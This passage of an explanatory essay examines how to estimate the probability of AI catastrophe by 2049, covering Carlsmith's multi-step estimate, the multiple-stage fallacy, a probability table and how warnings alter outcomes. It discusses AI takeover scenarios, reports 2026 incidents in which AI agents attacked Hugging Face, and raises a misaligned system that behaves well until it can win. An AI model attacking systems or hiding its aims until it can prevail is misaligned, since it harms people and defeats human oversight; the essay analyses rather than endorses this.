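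In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report raising his estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. Reviewers who filled in their own figures differed much more. David Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, arrived at far less than 1 percent, and Nate Soares of MIRI at more than 75 percent. Splitting the forecast into six steps shows where two people disagree, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

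### Why long multiplications can come out too low

The main objection to this method is that it invites what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 percent. If each of six steps really has a 95 percent chance, the event has a 74 percent chance. A cautious estimator who gives each step 80 percent gets 26 percent.

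People also forget what the earlier steps would teach them. Imagine someone who can't decide between two views of AI and gives each an even chance. If AI is hard to control, each of four steps towards disaster has a 90 percent chance. If it is easy to control, each has a 10 percent chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying four of those gives 6 percent. The correct answer is the average of the two views:

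(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.33

or 33 percent. The mistake lies in using 50 percent for every step. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second is 82 percent.

The last problem is that a chain of steps describes only one route to catastrophe. If misaligned machines could also cause a catastrophe in a way that skips one of Carlsmith's steps, the total probability must be higher than the product of the probabilities in his chain.

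These are good reasons to think that 5 percent understates Carlsmith's own views, and his revision supports this. They don't show that the right answer is high. A careful estimator can correct for all three errors, and judging the whole story at once can also mislead. People tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail, although each detail makes it less probable. The AI Impacts respondents who gave a higher figure when the question named a cause may have made this mistake. Comparing a multiplied estimate with a direct one is a useful check on both.

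### The four claims as a multiplication

The popular forecast needs its own chain of claims, with a deadline of 2049. Each figure below is a judgement, based on evidence from 2025 and 2026, of how likely a claim is if the earlier claims are true.

| Claim, by 2049 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human level | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| It becomes superintelligent | 50% | 75% | 95% |
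| It acts against people on a large scale, and they fail to stop it | 3% | 12% | 50% |
| It has the means to kill on a scale that threatens humanity, and does so | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Product | 0.3% | 4% | 37% |

The probabilities for human-level AI are high because, even if current trends continue at the slower estimated rates, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year by the mid-2030s. The probabilities for superintelligence are lower because nobody knows how much AI will speed up its own improvement, though after human-level AI there would probably be a decade or more of the fifty years left to reach it.

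The third row matters most because its high figure is about 17 times its low one, while no other row varies by more than a factor of three. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against a figure near zero, but they are a poor guide to far more capable systems.

The fourth row is well below 100 percent because machines could take power without killing most people. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has guessed that an AI takeover would on average kill half of the people alive, and would lead to extinction in about a quarter of cases. Surveys that count disempowerment together with extinction therefore overstate the chance of mass killing.

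The middle result of 4 percent falls within the expert panel's range of 1 to 5 percent by 2050. This mildly supports the arithmetic, but the two estimates are not independent, because anyone choosing such figures today has seen the surveys. The full range of results, from 0.3 to 37 percent, better reflects how much is known.

If robots must do most of the killing, the chain needs one more factor, because a hostile superintelligence could use other means. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts usually fear biological and chemical weapons and attacks on infrastructure. The expert panel most often expected smaller disasters to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and less often from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

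No survey has measured this factor. Adding robots makes the story more vivid but much less likely. A guess of one in ten would lower the middle result from 4 percent to 0.4 percent, and a guess of one in five would lower the high result from 37 percent to about 7 percent.

### Warnings that change the outcome

An asteroid's path does not depend on what astronomers say about it, but the behaviour of AI developers can depend on forecasts about AI. A warning that leads people to act may prevent what it predicts. In a simple model, the chance of catastrophe is

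p × (1 − a × e)

where p is the chance if nobody acts, a is the chance that people take serious action, and e is the share of the danger that this action removes. Williams's 70 percent is a value of p, since he assumed that there would be no regulation or slowdown. If there is an even chance of serious action and it would remove four fifths of the danger, his 70 percent becomes 42. A newspaper that prints the 70 without its condition has changed the forecast.

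The clearest attempt to act on such warnings is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. A later version had 1,386 names.

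*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for help to build the means of slowing down in case that becomes necessary. Many readers assumed it asked for more. The signatories said they wanted a government involved because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so even people who all prefer a slower pace may keep racing. Warwick described a similar trap for armies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented that the plan works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

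Some evidence suggests that warnings change behaviour. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The US government had suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, before that attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some of the institute's experts gave a global catastrophe a low probability because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. But Axios also reports that the US Treasury Secretary ruled out a pause, saying China would not join one.

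A smaller disaster can serve as a warning only if it happens before the larger one and people notice it. Systems as reckless as the agents that attacked Hugging Face give many warnings, but a misaligned system that behaves well until it can win would give none of this kind. How much to lower the probability to account for people's reactions therefore depends partly on whether AI becomes patient enough to wait like this before it becomes powerful.

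The possibility of prevention also makes the forecast harder to score. If 2049 passes without a catastrophe, some people will say that the danger was never serious and others that the warnings worked. Programmers had the same argument after the date bug in older software did little harm in 2000, following years of expensive repairs. The argument over AI will be easier to settle if developers publish what their safeguards catch.

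Forecasts can also make a disaster more likely. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that two people may give the same high probability of catastrophe, one because he thinks humanity can't prevent it and the other because he thinks humanity can but won't. If most people hold the second view but assume that everyone else holds the first, they may give up on measures that would have worked.
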